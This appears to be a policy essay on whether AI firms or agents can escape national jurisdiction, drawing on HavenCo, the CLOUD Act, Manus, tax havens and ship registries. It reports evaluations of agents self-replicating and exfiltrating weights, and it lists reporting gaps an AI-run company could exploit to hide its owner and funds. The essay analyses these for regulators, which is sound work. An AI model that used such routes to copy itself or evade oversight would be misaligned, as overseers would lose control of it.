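Within hours of an open-weight release, people in many countries may have downloaded the model, and the publisher won't know who most of them are. A government can make the publisher take the file down and order hosting sites on its territory to remove it, which will prevent some later downloads, but it can't retrieve the copies already on foreign disks. *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law* (Grimmelmann, 2012) describes the same problem with music and films. File-sharing networks let ordinary users spread them around the world irreversibly,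 and seven years of copyright lawsuits did little to stop this.

Governments keep some influence after a model's weights are released. Large models need expensive hardware, and a state can punish local businesses that run a banned one. An old copy also falls behind newer models, although anyone can keep training it. But the publisher can't undo the release, even if they regret it or a court threatens them with prison, so a rule against releasing a dangerous model has to take effect before the release.

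### Whether agents can move themselves

So far a human has organised the move. In April 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute used a set of tasks called RepliBench to test whether agents could carry out each part of it on their own. The five models it tested could often rent cloud servers and copy weights out of weakly protected systems. They had more trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would keep running. The institute concluded that the models posed no credible threat of self-replication at the time but were improving quickly. In December 2025 it reported that the success rate on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60%.

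Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported in March 2025 that 11 of 32 AI systems could copy themselves without human help. The systems had access to their own weights, which made the test easier in one important respect. An agent built on an open-weight model can download its weights, but one built on a leading company's closed model would have to steal them before it could copy itself.

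All of these results come from controlled tests, where nobody was trying to catch the agent and shut it down. They also predate 2026's models, so they probably understate what agents can now do. But even when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's network, their weights stayed where they were. The evidence therefore suggests that agents can perform many of the steps, but not that one has moved itself abroad and stayed in business there.

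### HavenCo

An agent or firm that wants to leave a jurisdiction still needs somewhere to put its servers. In 2000 a group of American entrepreneurs, led by Sean Hastings and Ryan Lackey, tried to sell server space through HavenCo, a data haven that would store material that was illegal in its customers' own countries. Hastings had already tried this in Anguilla, but gambling and pornography were illegal there and a court order could close a company.

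HavenCo instead put its machines on Sealand, a wartime anti-aircraft platform seven miles off the English coast. Roy Bates, a former pirate radio broadcaster, had occupied the platform in the 1960s and declared it a sovereign principality, a claim Britain has never accepted. The founders told investors that revenue could reach $65 million by the end of the third year, and *Wired* magazine put the company on its cover.

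Grimmelmann found that the business fell far short of its publicity. It had about ten customers, most of them gambling sites. The firm that supplied its cable connection to England went bankrupt in the dot-com crash, which caused a two-month outage. The backup satellite link carried 128 kilobits a second and would have taken about two years to transfer the terabyte model above. Hosting on Sealand cost about ten times as much as hosting on land.

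HavenCo then fell out with Sealand. It owed the Bates family large scheduled payments that it couldn't make. In 2002 the family turned away a customer who wanted to stream films from legally bought DVDs, because an adviser feared bad publicity and American pressure on Britain. That November, Sealand agreed to take over the company and restructure its debts. Lackey says the family broke the agreement within days, locked him out and in effect nationalised the business. Michael Bates, Roy's son, disputes this account and says he also put a lot into HavenCo and got almost nothing back. The company's website went offline in 2008.

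The legal scholars Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu treated HavenCo as a case of governments winning through their power over intermediaries, especially banks. Grimmelmann thinks this is right but incomplete, and argues that HavenCo also failed because it had too little law to rely on. It had chosen Sealand because no outside court had authority there, so it had no court to turn to when Sealand seized the servers.

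There was also very little demand for hosting on Sealand. A company that moved its emails there but stayed in business at home gained nothing, since a court could order it to produce any data it still controlled. Gambling firms needed a local company in each country where they took payments, and once they had one, they usually bought local hosting too. Customers with unpopular but lawful material could find a friendlier country. The Tibetan government in exile, for example, ended up with a host in Arkansas. Criminals could pay for an ordinary server with a stolen credit card.

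Much of this applies to AI. An operator who doesn't care about the law has little use for a haven, because the agent can run on cheap servers in several ordinary countries. A firm that wants to comply with a lighter law needs a haven that also has courts and banks. HavenCo is weaker evidence about what would happen if a recognised state, with its own power stations and police, offered the same service.

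### Reaching data through the company that controls it

A server's location does not settle which courts can reach it, and any HavenCo customers who thought it did were mistaken. The same issue arose for cloud companies in 2013, when American investigators in a drugs case served Microsoft with a warrant for emails it stored in Ireland. In July 2016 a federal appeals court ruled that the relevant statute did not reach data stored abroad. Some other providers then refused similar orders, even in investigations of crimes committed in the United States by American citizens, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019).

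Congress settled the matter while the case was before the Supreme Court by passing the CLOUD Act in March 2018. The Act requires a provider to disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is inside or outside the country. The government obtained a new warrant under the Act, and in April the justices declared the case moot (Howe, 2018, *Justices officially declare Microsoft email case moot*).

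The U.S. Department of Justice argues that the Act only restored the usual understanding. The Budapest Convention, a cybercrime treaty with more than 60 parties, already required each party to be able to compel companies on its territory to produce data they control, with no exception for data stored elsewhere. The alternative is a request under a mutual legal assistance treaty, which can take many months, and an agent could move its files hundreds of times in that period.

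The Act has limits that an agent's owner could exploit. An American court must have jurisdiction over the provider, so a Brazilian hosting firm with no business in the United States may be out of reach. If only the customer holds the encryption key, the provider may have nothing readable to hand over. The Act also deals with disclosure, so investigators could use it to get an agent's payment records and perhaps find its owner, but they would need some other legal power to shut down the agent's server.

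If they had that power, an order to an American cloud company could stop a server in Brazil, much as the directive to Anthropic took effect worldwide. For an agent trying to avoid American law, the hosting company's nationality may therefore matter more than the server's location.

On 3 June 2026 the European Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act with a four-tier scheme for sensitive government work. American companies can't meet its standards while they are subject to the CLOUD Act, according to Tech Times' *EU Tech Sovereignty Laws Target Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud in Sensitive Government* (2026). The News International's *US CLOUD Act sparks global concerns as Rubio directs diplomats to defend* (2026) reports that on 23 November Secretary of State Marco Rubio sent a cable ordering American diplomats to counter concerns about the CLOUD Act. If the European proposal becomes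 law and enlarges the market for non-American hosting, anyone trying to avoid American courts will have more providers to choose from. Most of those providers would be subject to European courts, so the change would mainly help people whose problem is with the United States.

A government can also try to keep its companies from building abroad. President Trump has vowed to tax American firms that build data centres in other countries, according to Hindustan Times' *Rubio tells diplomats to defend law that lets US access American tech* (2026), but he didn't explain how or under what legal authority.

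### Manus

Butterfly Effect, the Chinese-founded developer of the Manus agent, moved its company and much of its operation, so it is a better test than HavenCo of what an AI firm can leave behind. It started in 2022 with offices in Beijing and Wuhan and launched Manus in March 2025. That summer it rebranded Manus as a Singapore company and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal after Beijing* (2026). The move took months at most, and the firm did part of it by cutting staff instead of relocating them.

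China ordered Meta to undo its purchase of Manus. By June 2026, Meta had told staff to wind down their use of Manus, and the Manus founders were looking for $1 billion to buy the company back (Stan, 2026, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*).

Undoing the purchase also affected the product's users. On 11 August Manus told them that it would delete data that certain users had generated since 29 December 2025, the day of the sale, and gave those users until 23 August to back it up. It attributed the deletion to regulatory requirements "in specific parts of the world" without naming them. By early September Manus was operating independently again under its original founders, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026). It was still unclear who would own it, and China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations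 After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026) mentions discussions that could make the Chinese company Tencent its largest shareholder.

China probably still had leverage after the move because Manus's founders had built the company there and its earlier investors included Tencent. Meta may also have had its own reasons not to defy Beijing. An AI firm with foreign founders and no Chinese money might have ignored the same order. Founders planning a similar exit will probably try to replace their investors earlier, or leave before they have built anything their home government wants to keep.

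### Data embassies

Havens have so far needed their own land and electricity to host servers. With a data embassy, however, one country supplies the building and power while another country's law governs the data. Estonia has operated one in Luxembourg since 2018. It keeps copies of important government records there, and Luxembourg has agreed to treat the servers as inviolable, much as it would an ordinary embassy.

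Saudi Arabia proposed extending the idea to commercial computing in a draft Global AI Hub Law, which its communications regulator published for consultation in April 2025. The draft describes three kinds of hub:

- A private hub is for the exclusive use of a foreign government, which applies its own law there under an agreement with Saudi Arabia.
- An extended hub has a commercial operator, but the law of the foreign government that made the agreement applies.
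- A virtual hub belongs to a service provider in Saudi Arabia, and the law of a designated foreign state governs the customers' content.

The Estonian embassy is in operation, while the Saudi scheme is a much more ambitious proposal from 2025. Its likely customers are states and companies that want cheap Saudi power without putting their data under Saudi law. If the foreign state has strict rules, a data embassy extends them to a new place, which a regulator might welcome. But a small permissive state with no spare electricity could in principle let its law govern servers in Saudi Arabia. Saudi Arabia would have to accept that state as a partner, and could presumably end the arrangement if the servers caused trouble with a more important ally.

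### Data centres at sea and in orbit

Putting servers in the sea mostly helps to cool them. Microsoft ran 864 servers on the seabed off Scotland from 2018 to 2020 and later dropped the idea, while a commercial underwater data centre operates off the Chinese island of Hainan. Both sites are in coastal waters, where the coastal state's law applies. Britain extended its territorial waters to 12 nautical miles in 1987, which brought Sealand inside them. On the high seas, a floating data centre would mainly be under the law of the country where it was registered, and it would still need a cable or satellite link to customers on land.

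There are larger plans for data centres in orbit. On 25 November 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) approved part of SpaceX's application for up to one million data-centre satellites and deferred the rest, according to EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan for Up to 1 Million Orbital Compute* (2026). *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers* (Neenan, 2026) reports that SpaceX must have the first satellite in orbit by November 2033 and the whole constellation by November 2040. Launches so far have been much smaller. A Chinese group launched 12 computing satellites in May 2025, and the American start-up Starcloud launched a satellite with an Nvidia data-centre chip in November of that year.

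Szondy (2026) writes in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* that the plan would avoid the physical and regulatory limits on data centres on the ground. This seems right for planning permission and grid connections, but not for AI law. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the state that registers a space object keeps jurisdiction and control over it. The treaty also makes states responsible for what their companies do in space and requires them to authorise and supervise it. An American satellite over Brazil is therefore still under American jurisdiction, and the FCC's conditions show that the United States already uses its power to license such satellites.

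An owner could look for a state willing to register satellites and ask few questions. There are fewer states to choose from than when registering a company, because a separate UN convention requires a launching state to register the satellite. A launching state is one that launches the satellite, arranges the launch, or has its territory or facility used for it. A permissive state could qualify by arranging a launch for the owner, but the rocket would probably still take off from one of the few countries with a launch industry, and that country could refuse.

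## Offshore finance and tax havens

Offshore finance rarely requires anyone to move equipment or staff. A French saver who hides money in Switzerland stays in France, and a company that books its profits in Bermuda can keep its engineers, offices and customers where they are. Governments have made two serious attempts since 2009 to stop people hiding money offshore, and economists have measured where the money went each time. Those measurements are much better evidence of how owners respond to enforcement than single cases like HavenCo or Manus.

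### Hiding the owner

A shell company does no real business and exists mainly to hold assets. Suppose the French saver sets up a company in Panama, which opens an account at a Swiss bank. The company legally owns the account, although the saver controls it and spends the money. A trust has a similar effect. A trustee in Jersey, for example, legally owns the assets but must manage them for the people named in the trust's documents.

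Owners can stack these arrangements. The Panamanian company might belong to a company in the British Virgin Islands, which belongs to the trust in Jersey. An investigator who starts from the Swiss account may need answers from three more governments, one after another, while the owner can add another company in a few minutes. Johannesen and Zucman (2014), in *The End of Bank Secrecy*, found that almost a quarter of all bank deposits in havens belonged on paper to residents of other havens, which they attributed to the widespread use of shells.

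The layers would matter much less if the Swiss bank told France who was behind the company, which money-laundering rules require the bank to know. But Swiss secrecy law used to keep that information from foreign tax authorities, so France had to rely on savers to declare their own income. A French bank, by contrast, reports its customers' investment income to the tax office automatically.

### Moving profits on paper

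Multinational companies mostly use havens by setting the prices their subsidiaries charge one another so that profit appears where tax is low. This is often lawful.

Suppose an AI company earns $100 million a year from customers at home, spends $60 million on staff and computing there, and pays 25% tax on the remaining $40 million. It transfers the rights to its model, which its own engineers built, to a subsidiary in a haven with a 5% tax rate. The company then pays the subsidiary $32 million a year to use the model.

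| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue at home | $100m | $100m |
| Staff and computing at home | $60m | $60m |
| Licence fee to the subsidiary | $0 | $32m |
| Taxable profit at home | $40m | $8m |
| Home tax at 25% | $10m | $2m |
| Taxable profit in the haven | $0 | $32m |
| Haven tax at 5% | $0 | $1.6m |
| Total tax | $10m | $3.6m |

The group saves $6.4 million a year in tax without moving any servers. The home country loses $8 million and the haven gains $1.6 million, which may be a lot for a small island that provides little more than an office address.

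Tax authorities usually require the subsidiary to charge what an unrelated company would charge. That works for wheat or steel, but there may be no comparable sale of a unique AI model, so the authority has to argue about what the model is worth. The home country can also tax the original transfer of the rights, which gives the company a reason to transfer them early, before the model has earned much. Companies can also shift profits through management fees or interest on loans between subsidiaries.

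### How much is offshore

Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman (2022), in *The Missing Profits of Nations*, estimated the scale of profit shifting by comparing profits with wages. Local firms in havens typically made 30 to 40 cents of pre-tax profit for each dollar they paid in wages, while foreign-owned firms in Ireland reported $8. Some of the gap could reflect real differences, such as foreign firms using more machinery, but differences in the use of capital explained no more than 10% of the excess. After allowing for such factors, they concluded that multinationals shifted 36% of the profits they made outside their home countries to havens in 2015, or about $616 billion. American multinationals shifted more than half of theirs, and other multinationals about a quarter.

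The EU Tax Observatory, a research centre in Paris, later estimated that multinationals shifted $1 trillion in profits in 2022, according to Agence Europe's *EU Tax Observatory deplores increase in transfer of profits by multinational companies*. The lost tax came to almost 10% of all corporate tax revenue. In *The “Missing Profits of Nations” Mistakes Tax Competition for Tax Evasion*, Hodge argues that an early version of the 36% estimate confuses the two. This is a fair objection to the wording, because much profit shifting is legal. But the method measures where profits appear, and the gap between profits and wages in Ireland would be just as large if every licence fee were legal.

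Household wealth offshore is harder to measure because its owners often hide it. Researchers estimate it using a gap in international statistics. If a French resident holds American shares through a Swiss bank, the United States records the shares as foreign-owned, but French statisticians don't know about them and Swiss statisticians correctly leave them out. Recorded liabilities worldwide therefore exceed recorded assets. *Global Offshore Wealth, 2001-2023* (Faye, Godar and colleagues, 2025) uses this gap and data on bank deposits to estimate that households held about $13 trillion offshore in 2023. That was roughly 10% of world GDP and 7% of household financial wealth, and neither share had shown a clear trend since 2001.

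Switzerland managed almost half of all offshore wealth before the 2008 financial crisis, but 22% in 2023. By then Hong Kong and the United Kingdom each managed about 20%, and Singapore and the United States about 10% each. *Offshore Wealth and Uneven Transparency* (Godar and Vergara, 2026) adds that high-income countries still own most of this wealth, but that the share owned by upper-middle-income countries has grown.

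Holding wealth offshore is legal if the owner declares it. Before the reforms described below, owners failed to declare more than 90% of their offshore wealth, according to *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency* (Parrinello, 2026).

### The treaties of 2009

In August 2009 Switzerland agreed to give French tax authorities bank information on request. Over the following months, someone taped one of France's richest people and her wealth manager discussing two undeclared Swiss accounts worth $160 million. The manager thought it too risky to leave the money in Switzerland or bring it back to France. He suggested moving it to Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay, none of which had promised France any information. The tapes became public, and the money eventually went back to France.

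The French treaty was part of a much larger campaign. In April 2009 the G20, a group of large economies, had threatened havens with sanctions unless each signed at least 12 such treaties. Havens signed more than 300 by the end of the year. Almost a third of that year's treaties were between havens. These counted towards the 12 but did not help countries like France.

Johannesen and Zucman tested whether most savers behaved like the wealth manager. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, gave them confidential quarterly figures for deposits in 13 havens, broken down by the depositor's country, from the end of 2003 to the middle of 2011. They could see, for example, how much French residents held in Switzerland before and after the treaty, and compare the change with the change in deposits between pairs of countries that had signed no treaty.

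A treaty between a country and a tax haven reduced the deposits that the country's residents held there by about 11%. Many of those deposits belonged to companies that were not evading tax, so if tax evaders owned about half, their deposits fell by about 22%. But each additional treaty a country signed raised its residents' deposits by about 1.2% in every haven that still had no treaty with it, with no increase in havens that did. Total deposits in havens stayed at around $2.7 trillion from 2007 to 2011, so most of the money that moved seems to have gone to another haven. Cyprus signed two treaties that met the international standard and its deposits grew by 60%, while Guernsey signed 19 and its deposits fell by 15%.

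Compliant havens might have been losing business anyway, for instance because of the financial crisis. To check, Johannesen and Zucman looked at deposits that banks hold with one another, which are unrelated to personal tax evasion. The treaties had no effect on those deposits, which makes another cause unlikely. The deposit figures can't show whether savers left their money in place and began declaring it, but in separate Swiss data, residents of European countries that had signed a treaty with Switzerland declared no more of their Swiss interest than residents of countries that hadn't.

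The treaties were weak partly because a government had to name a taxpayer and document its suspicion before it could request information. Between 2006 and 2010 the United States made only 894 requests under more than 80 treaties, although in 2008 a single Swiss bank admitted that more than 19,000 of its American clients had undeclared accounts.

The threshold of 12 also gave havens a reason to stop at 12 treaties, since that number took them off the blacklist and each further treaty would drive away customers. Money that left the havens that signed treaties moved to those that held out.

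### Automatic exchange

The next reform removed the need for suspicion and closed most of the gaps between countries. Under the Common Reporting Standard (CRS), announced in 2014, a bank identifies its foreign customers and reports their balances, interest and dividends to its own tax authority every year. That authority sends the reports to the countries where the customers live. More than 100 countries had begun exchanging data by 2018, including all the large offshore centres except the United States. The United States has its own system, which requires foreign banks to report on their American customers and imposes a withholding tax on banks that refuse, but it sends other countries much less information in return.

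This exception seems to have mattered. Casi, Spengel and Stage (2020), in *Cross border tax evasion after the common reporting standard*, compared deposits in havens with deposits in ordinary countries from late 2014 to September 2017. Deposits in havens fell by 11.5%. This is close to the 11% from the earlier study, but it is a fall for havens as a group, whereas the 2009 treaties mainly moved money among them. Casi and colleagues found about $45 billion less in havens and about $55 billion more in the United States. The deposit data are totals, so nobody can trace individual deposits from havens to the United States, but the US rise began when the new rules took effect and lasted to the end of the period. The EU Tax Observatory summarises other research which found that automatic exchange reduced deposits in havens by 25% on average and that exchange on request had a much smaller effect.

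The best evidence comes from Denmark. *Taxing Capital in a Globalized World* (Boas, Johannesen and colleagues, 2026) matched every report that foreign banks sent to the Danish tax authority, about 650,000 a year, with data on Danes' income, wealth and bank transfers. It measured three responses.

- Owners brought home about 40% of the wealth that would otherwise have stayed hidden. To estimate this, the researchers compared money that Danes received from their own haven accounts with money they received from other people's haven accounts, such as wages and fees. The two had moved together from 2005 to 2012. After the G20 endorsed automatic exchange in 2013, transfers from people's own accounts rose by about 150% relative to the others, and almost all of the rise came from the richest 1%.
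- Owners left another 20% abroad but started declaring it.
- About 10% was still undeclared, but random audits showed that the authority could now find it and collect the tax.

Together these reduced the tax that Denmark lost to offshore evasion by about 70%. But in close to 30% of cases where a Dane moved money to or from their own account abroad, the foreign bank had sent no report. Denmark can't audit or fine a bank in Singapore as easily as one in Copenhagen, and Singapore loses no tax if its bank fails to report a Danish customer.

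It is unclear how far the Danish result applies elsewhere. Oxford University Centre for Business Taxation's *The Compliance Effects of Automatic Information Exchange* warns that developing countries with less capacity to process the reports may benefit less. Boas and colleagues cite newer studies of France, South Africa and Colombia that also point to large improvements. Enforcement by the havens matters too. Parrinello describes research in which strict enforcement increased the money repatriated by up to 73%, while weak enforcement produced no response.

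The worldwide totals are harder to reconcile with the Danish result. If 90% of offshore wealth was hidden and owners everywhere had moved 40% of that back to their home countries, the total should have fallen by more than a third. Faye and colleagues found no such fall. New money, much of it from growing Asian economies, may have replaced what left, and many owners probably declared their accounts without closing them. People also hold money offshore to avoid currency controls, sanctions or a divorcing spouse. The EU Tax Observatory's *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024* credits automatic exchange with cutting offshore evasion by a factor of three, but that figure extrapolates from the Danish result to the rest of the world. Oxfam (2026) used the report's scenarios to estimate that $3.55 trillion of offshore wealth remained untaxed in 2024, so its estimate has the same weakness.

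### Gaps that an AI-run company could use

Parrinello lists several ways to avoid the reports. Some are mainly useful to people, such as buying property instead of shares, or buying a passport so that the bank reports to the wrong country, but others would suit an AI-run company quite well.

The standard separates passive companies, which mostly hold investments, from active ones, which do business. A bank must look for the people behind a passive company but not behind an active one. The theory is that an operating business has premises, employees and a local presence, so its owner can't easily move it to avoid tax. An AI-run company that sells translation or trading services could count as active without premises or employees. Its bank would then have no duty under the standard to find out who owned it, even though the company might be as easy to relocate as a shell. The customer is also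 the first to declare which type of company it is, and a bank that wants to keep the customer may not check the declaration carefully.

Some companies can report on themselves. A company that hires an outside manager for part of its investments can become a "financial institution" under the rules, and the duty to report may then pass from the bank to the company. One large bank on the Isle of Man did not have to report 81% of the wealth of its customers from participating countries. That duty fell to funds, trust companies and similar firms, some of which the customers controlled.

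The original standard also left out cryptocurrency, the money an agent can most easily hold by itself. By January 2026, 75 countries had committed to share reports from crypto exchanges and wallet providers. These reports will cover an agent that converts its earnings through an exchange, but one that keeps its own keys and pays its suppliers in cryptocurrency may have no intermediary to report it.

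### How an agent differs from an account holder

A bank deposit or a licence fee can move to a haven without changing the real economy, but a working agent still needs computing power and customers. Experience with tax havens therefore probably overstates how easily a large AI business could leave a country, although it is a good guide to where the business could put its profits and its registered owner. For a small operator that can leave within a day, the difference between moving money and moving the business is slight.

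This affects how a state should write its limits. In the worked example, the company's taxable profit at home fell from $40 million to $8 million. If the home state capped AI companies by profit, or set their required reserves as a share of profit, it would have treated the company as 80% smaller even though the same agents served the same customers. A limit on the computing power the agents use, or on the number of customers they serve, would have applied as before.

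Identifying an account's owner could be harder with AI agents than it was for Denmark, whose tax authority matched accounts to taxpayers by tax number, name, date of birth and address. This matching often fails even for humans when they own accounts through a company. Parrinello reports that tax authorities could match 82% to 96% of accounts that individuals held directly, but only 60% of passive companies in Denmark and Britain. An agent has no date of birth and can divide its money among many wallets or companies. It also has no country of residence to receive the report. If a memberless company of the kind Bayern describes were resident in a haven, a foreign bank would send its report to the haven.

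Harm caused by AI agents can also differ from tax evasion in its timing and its victims. Tax evasion mainly harms the country where the evader lives, and that country can still collect the tax, with a penalty, when a report arrives the following year. An agent that breaks into a hospital's network may harm patients who have never dealt with it, in a country that would receive no report about the agent's money. The agent could also empty its account and close its company months before the annual report is due.

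## Flags of convenience in shipping

A shipowner can change the law that governs a merchant ship almost as easily as the law that governs a bank account, although the ship is much harder to hide. A Greek shipowner can register a tanker in Liberia even if the tanker never goes there. A register that accepts foreign-owned ships is called an open registry, and critics say that ships on it fly a flag of convenience. Governments have had little success in stopping open registries from competing for ships. They have done better by inspecting ships in port, although the operators of hundreds of tankers have recently evaded those controls too.

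### What a flag does

No country has territory on the high seas, so the law of the sea relies on nationality. A ship has the nationality of the state that registers it, called the flag state, and on the high seas only that state can normally enforce law on board. A ship without a nationality has no such protection from other states, and any country's warship may stop it to check its papers. It will also have trouble doing business, because ports, insurers and lenders ask for proof of registration.

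Under the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a flag state must make sure that its ships are seaworthy and regularly surveyed and that their crews are qualified. It must also regulate working conditions on board and investigate serious accidents. Many flag states delegate the surveys to private classification societies, which the shipowner usually chooses and pays. An owner can therefore shop for a lenient surveyor as well as a lenient flag state.

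The Convention also requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state, but doesn't define one. A country that thinks a flag state has lost control of a ship can report this to the flag state, which must then investigate. In 1999 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea weakened the requirement further. Guinea had seized the *Saiga*, a tanker registered in Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and argued that the ship had no genuine link with that country. The tribunal ruled that the requirement exists to make flag states carry out their duties better, and that other states can't use it to challenge a registration.

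A 1986 UN treaty tried to define the "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state by requiring the state's nationals to own or crew part of its fleet. The treaty has never come into force, because that required 40 countries with a combined quarter of the world's tonnage to join. The large open registries held much of that tonnage and had little reason to join.

### Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands

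American shipowners began moving their ships to Panama's registry in 1919. The United States had recently tightened its rules on seafarers' pay, hours and safety, and owners who registered in Panama could hire cheaper foreign crews. During Prohibition, they could also serve alcohol on board.

Liberia's register opened in 1948 and was largely the idea of Edward Stettinius, a former US Secretary of State. His company ran it, paid a quarter of the revenue to the Liberian government and a tenth to social programmes there, and kept the rest. By the late 1960s Liberia had overtaken Britain as the world's largest register. It kept operating through the civil wars that began in 1989 because its managers worked from the United States. The company that then managed it also helped to build a register for the Marshall Islands, a Pacific country of about 40,000 people. So a state can have a leading register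 without much of a maritime administration at home, or even a functioning government.

*Maritime and other transport* (2026), by the UN trade and development body UNCTAD, measures fleets by deadweight tonnage, the weight that ships can carry. On 1 January 2026, ships registered in Liberia made up 447 million of the world's 2.5 billion tonnes, or about 18%. Panama had 350 million (14%) and the Marshall Islands 318 million (13%). Liberia's fleet has grown especially fast since 2018, while Panama's has stayed fairly level for a decade.

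According to UNCTAD's *Review of maritime transport 2025* (2025), 70% of the world's shipping tonnage flew the flag of a country other than its owner's at the start of 2025. Greek owners had the largest fleet and kept 88% of it under foreign flags. In 1999 the American container line Sea-Land (unrelated to the Sealand platform) had 28 of its 63 ships under foreign flags, which saved it up to $3.5 million a year on each.

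### Cheaper registers at home

Traditional maritime states responded to flags of convenience by opening second registers with some of the same advantages. British shipowners could use the Isle of Man register from 1984, and Norway opened the Norwegian International Ship Register in 1987, after many owners had left its ordinary register. The new register let owners hire foreign crews at foreign wages while keeping the Norwegian flag. In exchange, Norway largely barred these ships from trade between Norwegian ports, which protected the jobs of Norwegian crews on those routes.

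These registers won back only part of the business. At the start of 2025, Norway's had 18.9 million deadweight tonnes, Denmark's 25.2 million, the Isle of Man's 19.9 million and Portugal's register in Madeira 35.8 million. Together they were less than a quarter the size of Liberia's. UNCTAD also reports that Norwegian owners still had 68% of their tonnage under foreign flags, compared with about half for Danish owners.

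Norway competed mainly on crew costs and seems to have kept its safety standards. European inspectors detained 1.3% of the Norwegian ships they inspected between 2023 and 2025, one of the lowest rates of any large flag. A government that loses business to havens may therefore be able to drop its most expensive rules while keeping the ones that prevent accidents. But in Norway, seafarers lost well-paid jobs to foreign crews.

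### How port state control works

In 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, a Liberian-flagged tanker, ran aground off Brittany and spilled its oil cargo. France suffered the damage, but Liberia was responsible for the ship's standards. In 1982, 14 European countries agreed to coordinate inspections of foreign ships in their ports under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU), which now has 27 members, including Canada. Inspectors don't need the flag state's permission because a ship in port is in the port state's territory.

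An inspection under the Paris system has five main stages.

1. Before the ship arrives, a shared database gives it a risk profile based on its age and type, its own record, and the records of its flag, operator and classification society. A low-risk ship can go two to three years between routine inspections, while a high-risk ship is due for one every five or six months.
2. Officers board the ship and check its certificates, crew and general condition. If something looks wrong, they inspect it in more detail.
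3. The owner must correct any defects, often before the ship leaves. If the defects make it unsafe to sail, the officers detain it until someone repairs them.
4. A ship with repeated detentions can lose access to every port in the region.
5. Each inspection also counts towards the flag's record for the next three years, which feeds back into the risk profile of every ship under that flag.

A detention is expensive because the owner pays for the repairs and the ship earns nothing while it waits. The last stage also makes one owner's bad ship a problem for every other owner under the same flag. This gives owners of good ships a reason to avoid flags that accept bad ones, so a registry that wants their fees has a reason to turn bad ships away.

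The Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 16,474 inspections in 2025. Officers found defects in 9,879 of them, detained ships 688 times (4.18% of inspections) and issued 19 bans. The report sorts flags into white, grey and black lists, from best to worst, based on the number of detentions over three years. A flag needs at least 30 inspections in that period to appear (Paris MoU press release, 2026).

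The lists allow for luck. They start from a yardstick of 7% detentions and add a margin for chance on either side. For a flag with N inspections, the two limits are

0.07N ± (0.5 + 1.645 × √(0.07 × 0.93 × N))

A flag with fewer detentions than the lower limit goes on the white list, one with more than the upper limit goes on the black list, and one in between goes on the grey list. Panama had 5,731 inspections, so 7% would be about 401 detentions. The margin is about 32, so the limits are about 369 and 433. Panama had 338 detentions, which put it on the white list.

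| Flag | Inspections, 2023–2025 | Detentions | Rate | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1,742 | 23 | 1.3% | White |
| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% | White |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% | White |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | White |
| Palau | 517 | 60 | 11.6% | Black |
| Comoros | 254 | 59 | 23.2% | Black |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% | Black |

The three largest open registries are all on the white list, but the standard for inclusion is fairly low. The list's benchmark detention rate is well above the average of about 4%, so Panama can do worse than average and still qualify. MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026) reports that the International Chamber of Shipping, which represents shipowners, also rated the five largest open registries favourably, giving each at most one negative mark out of a possible 19.

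### Whether inspections made ships safer

Pierre Cariou, Maximo Mejia and François-Charles Wolff (2008) studied Swedish inspection records and found that ships had about 63% fewer defects at their next inspection than at the one before. Some of that fall could be chance, since a ship inspected on an unusually bad day will tend to look better the next time. Sabine Knapp and Philip Hans Franses (2007) estimated that each inspection cut a ship's probability of a very serious accident by about 5%. This effect is smaller, but preventing accidents is closer to the purpose of inspections than reducing def
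counts.

The Tokyo MoU, which covers ports in Asia and the Pacific, carried out 35,546 inspections in 2025. It says its work has helped eliminate substandard ships and cites a falling casualty rate that correlates strongly with the detention rate, according to *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025*. Ship design, navigation equipment and training changed over the same decades, so the correlation alone can't show how much the inspections contributed.

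Detention rates are also hard to interpret. The Paris rate rose from 3.49% in 2021 to 4.18% in 2025, which could mean worse ships, stricter officers or better targeting. The Paris MoU treats the rise as a possible sign of falling standards but found no single type of defect behind it. American officers detained ships in 0.85% of 8,999 examinations in 2025, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *2025 Port State Control Annual Report Posted* (2026). The gap between the two rates may reflect which ships call at American ports and how officers select them as much as the quality of the inspections.

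In *Flagging Standards* (2006), the political scientist Elizabeth DeSombre found that competition for ships had not driven every open registry to the lowest possible standards. Some raised their standards when a group of states or firms that controlled something valuable, such as a port or a market, denied access to ships from registries that fell short. These registries often ended up with standards well above those of the worst flags but below those of the strictest.

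In one of her examples, many fishing boats in the 1990s used the flags of Panama, Belize and Honduras to avoid catch limits on Atlantic bluefin tuna. The commission that sets those limits told its members, including Japan, the main buyer, to stop importing the fish from these countries. Panama then joined the commission and tightened control over its boats, and the members lifted the ban. The members did not need to prove that any boat lacked a genuine link with Panama in order to impose the ban.

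DeSombre's account fits the Paris lists quite well. But a registry can improve its record by expelling its worst ships, which may then register in Comoros or Cameroon without getting any safer. The total number of bad ships falls only if some owners repair or scrap them, or can't find enough work for them. For much of this period, a tanker that couldn't enter European, American or Japanese ports lost a large part of its market.

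### Tankers that avoid strict ports

Western sanctions on Russian oil after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine created plenty of work for tankers that avoid European ports, because they can carry the oil directly to buyers in India or China. These tankers are usually called the shadow fleet. Many are old, with unclear owners and little or no insurance. They still pass close to European coasts, and the Paris MoU warns that ships which do this without calling at a port fall outside its inspection system. A ship in the Russian trade loses very little by being excluded from European ports, so L in the earlier formula is close to zero.

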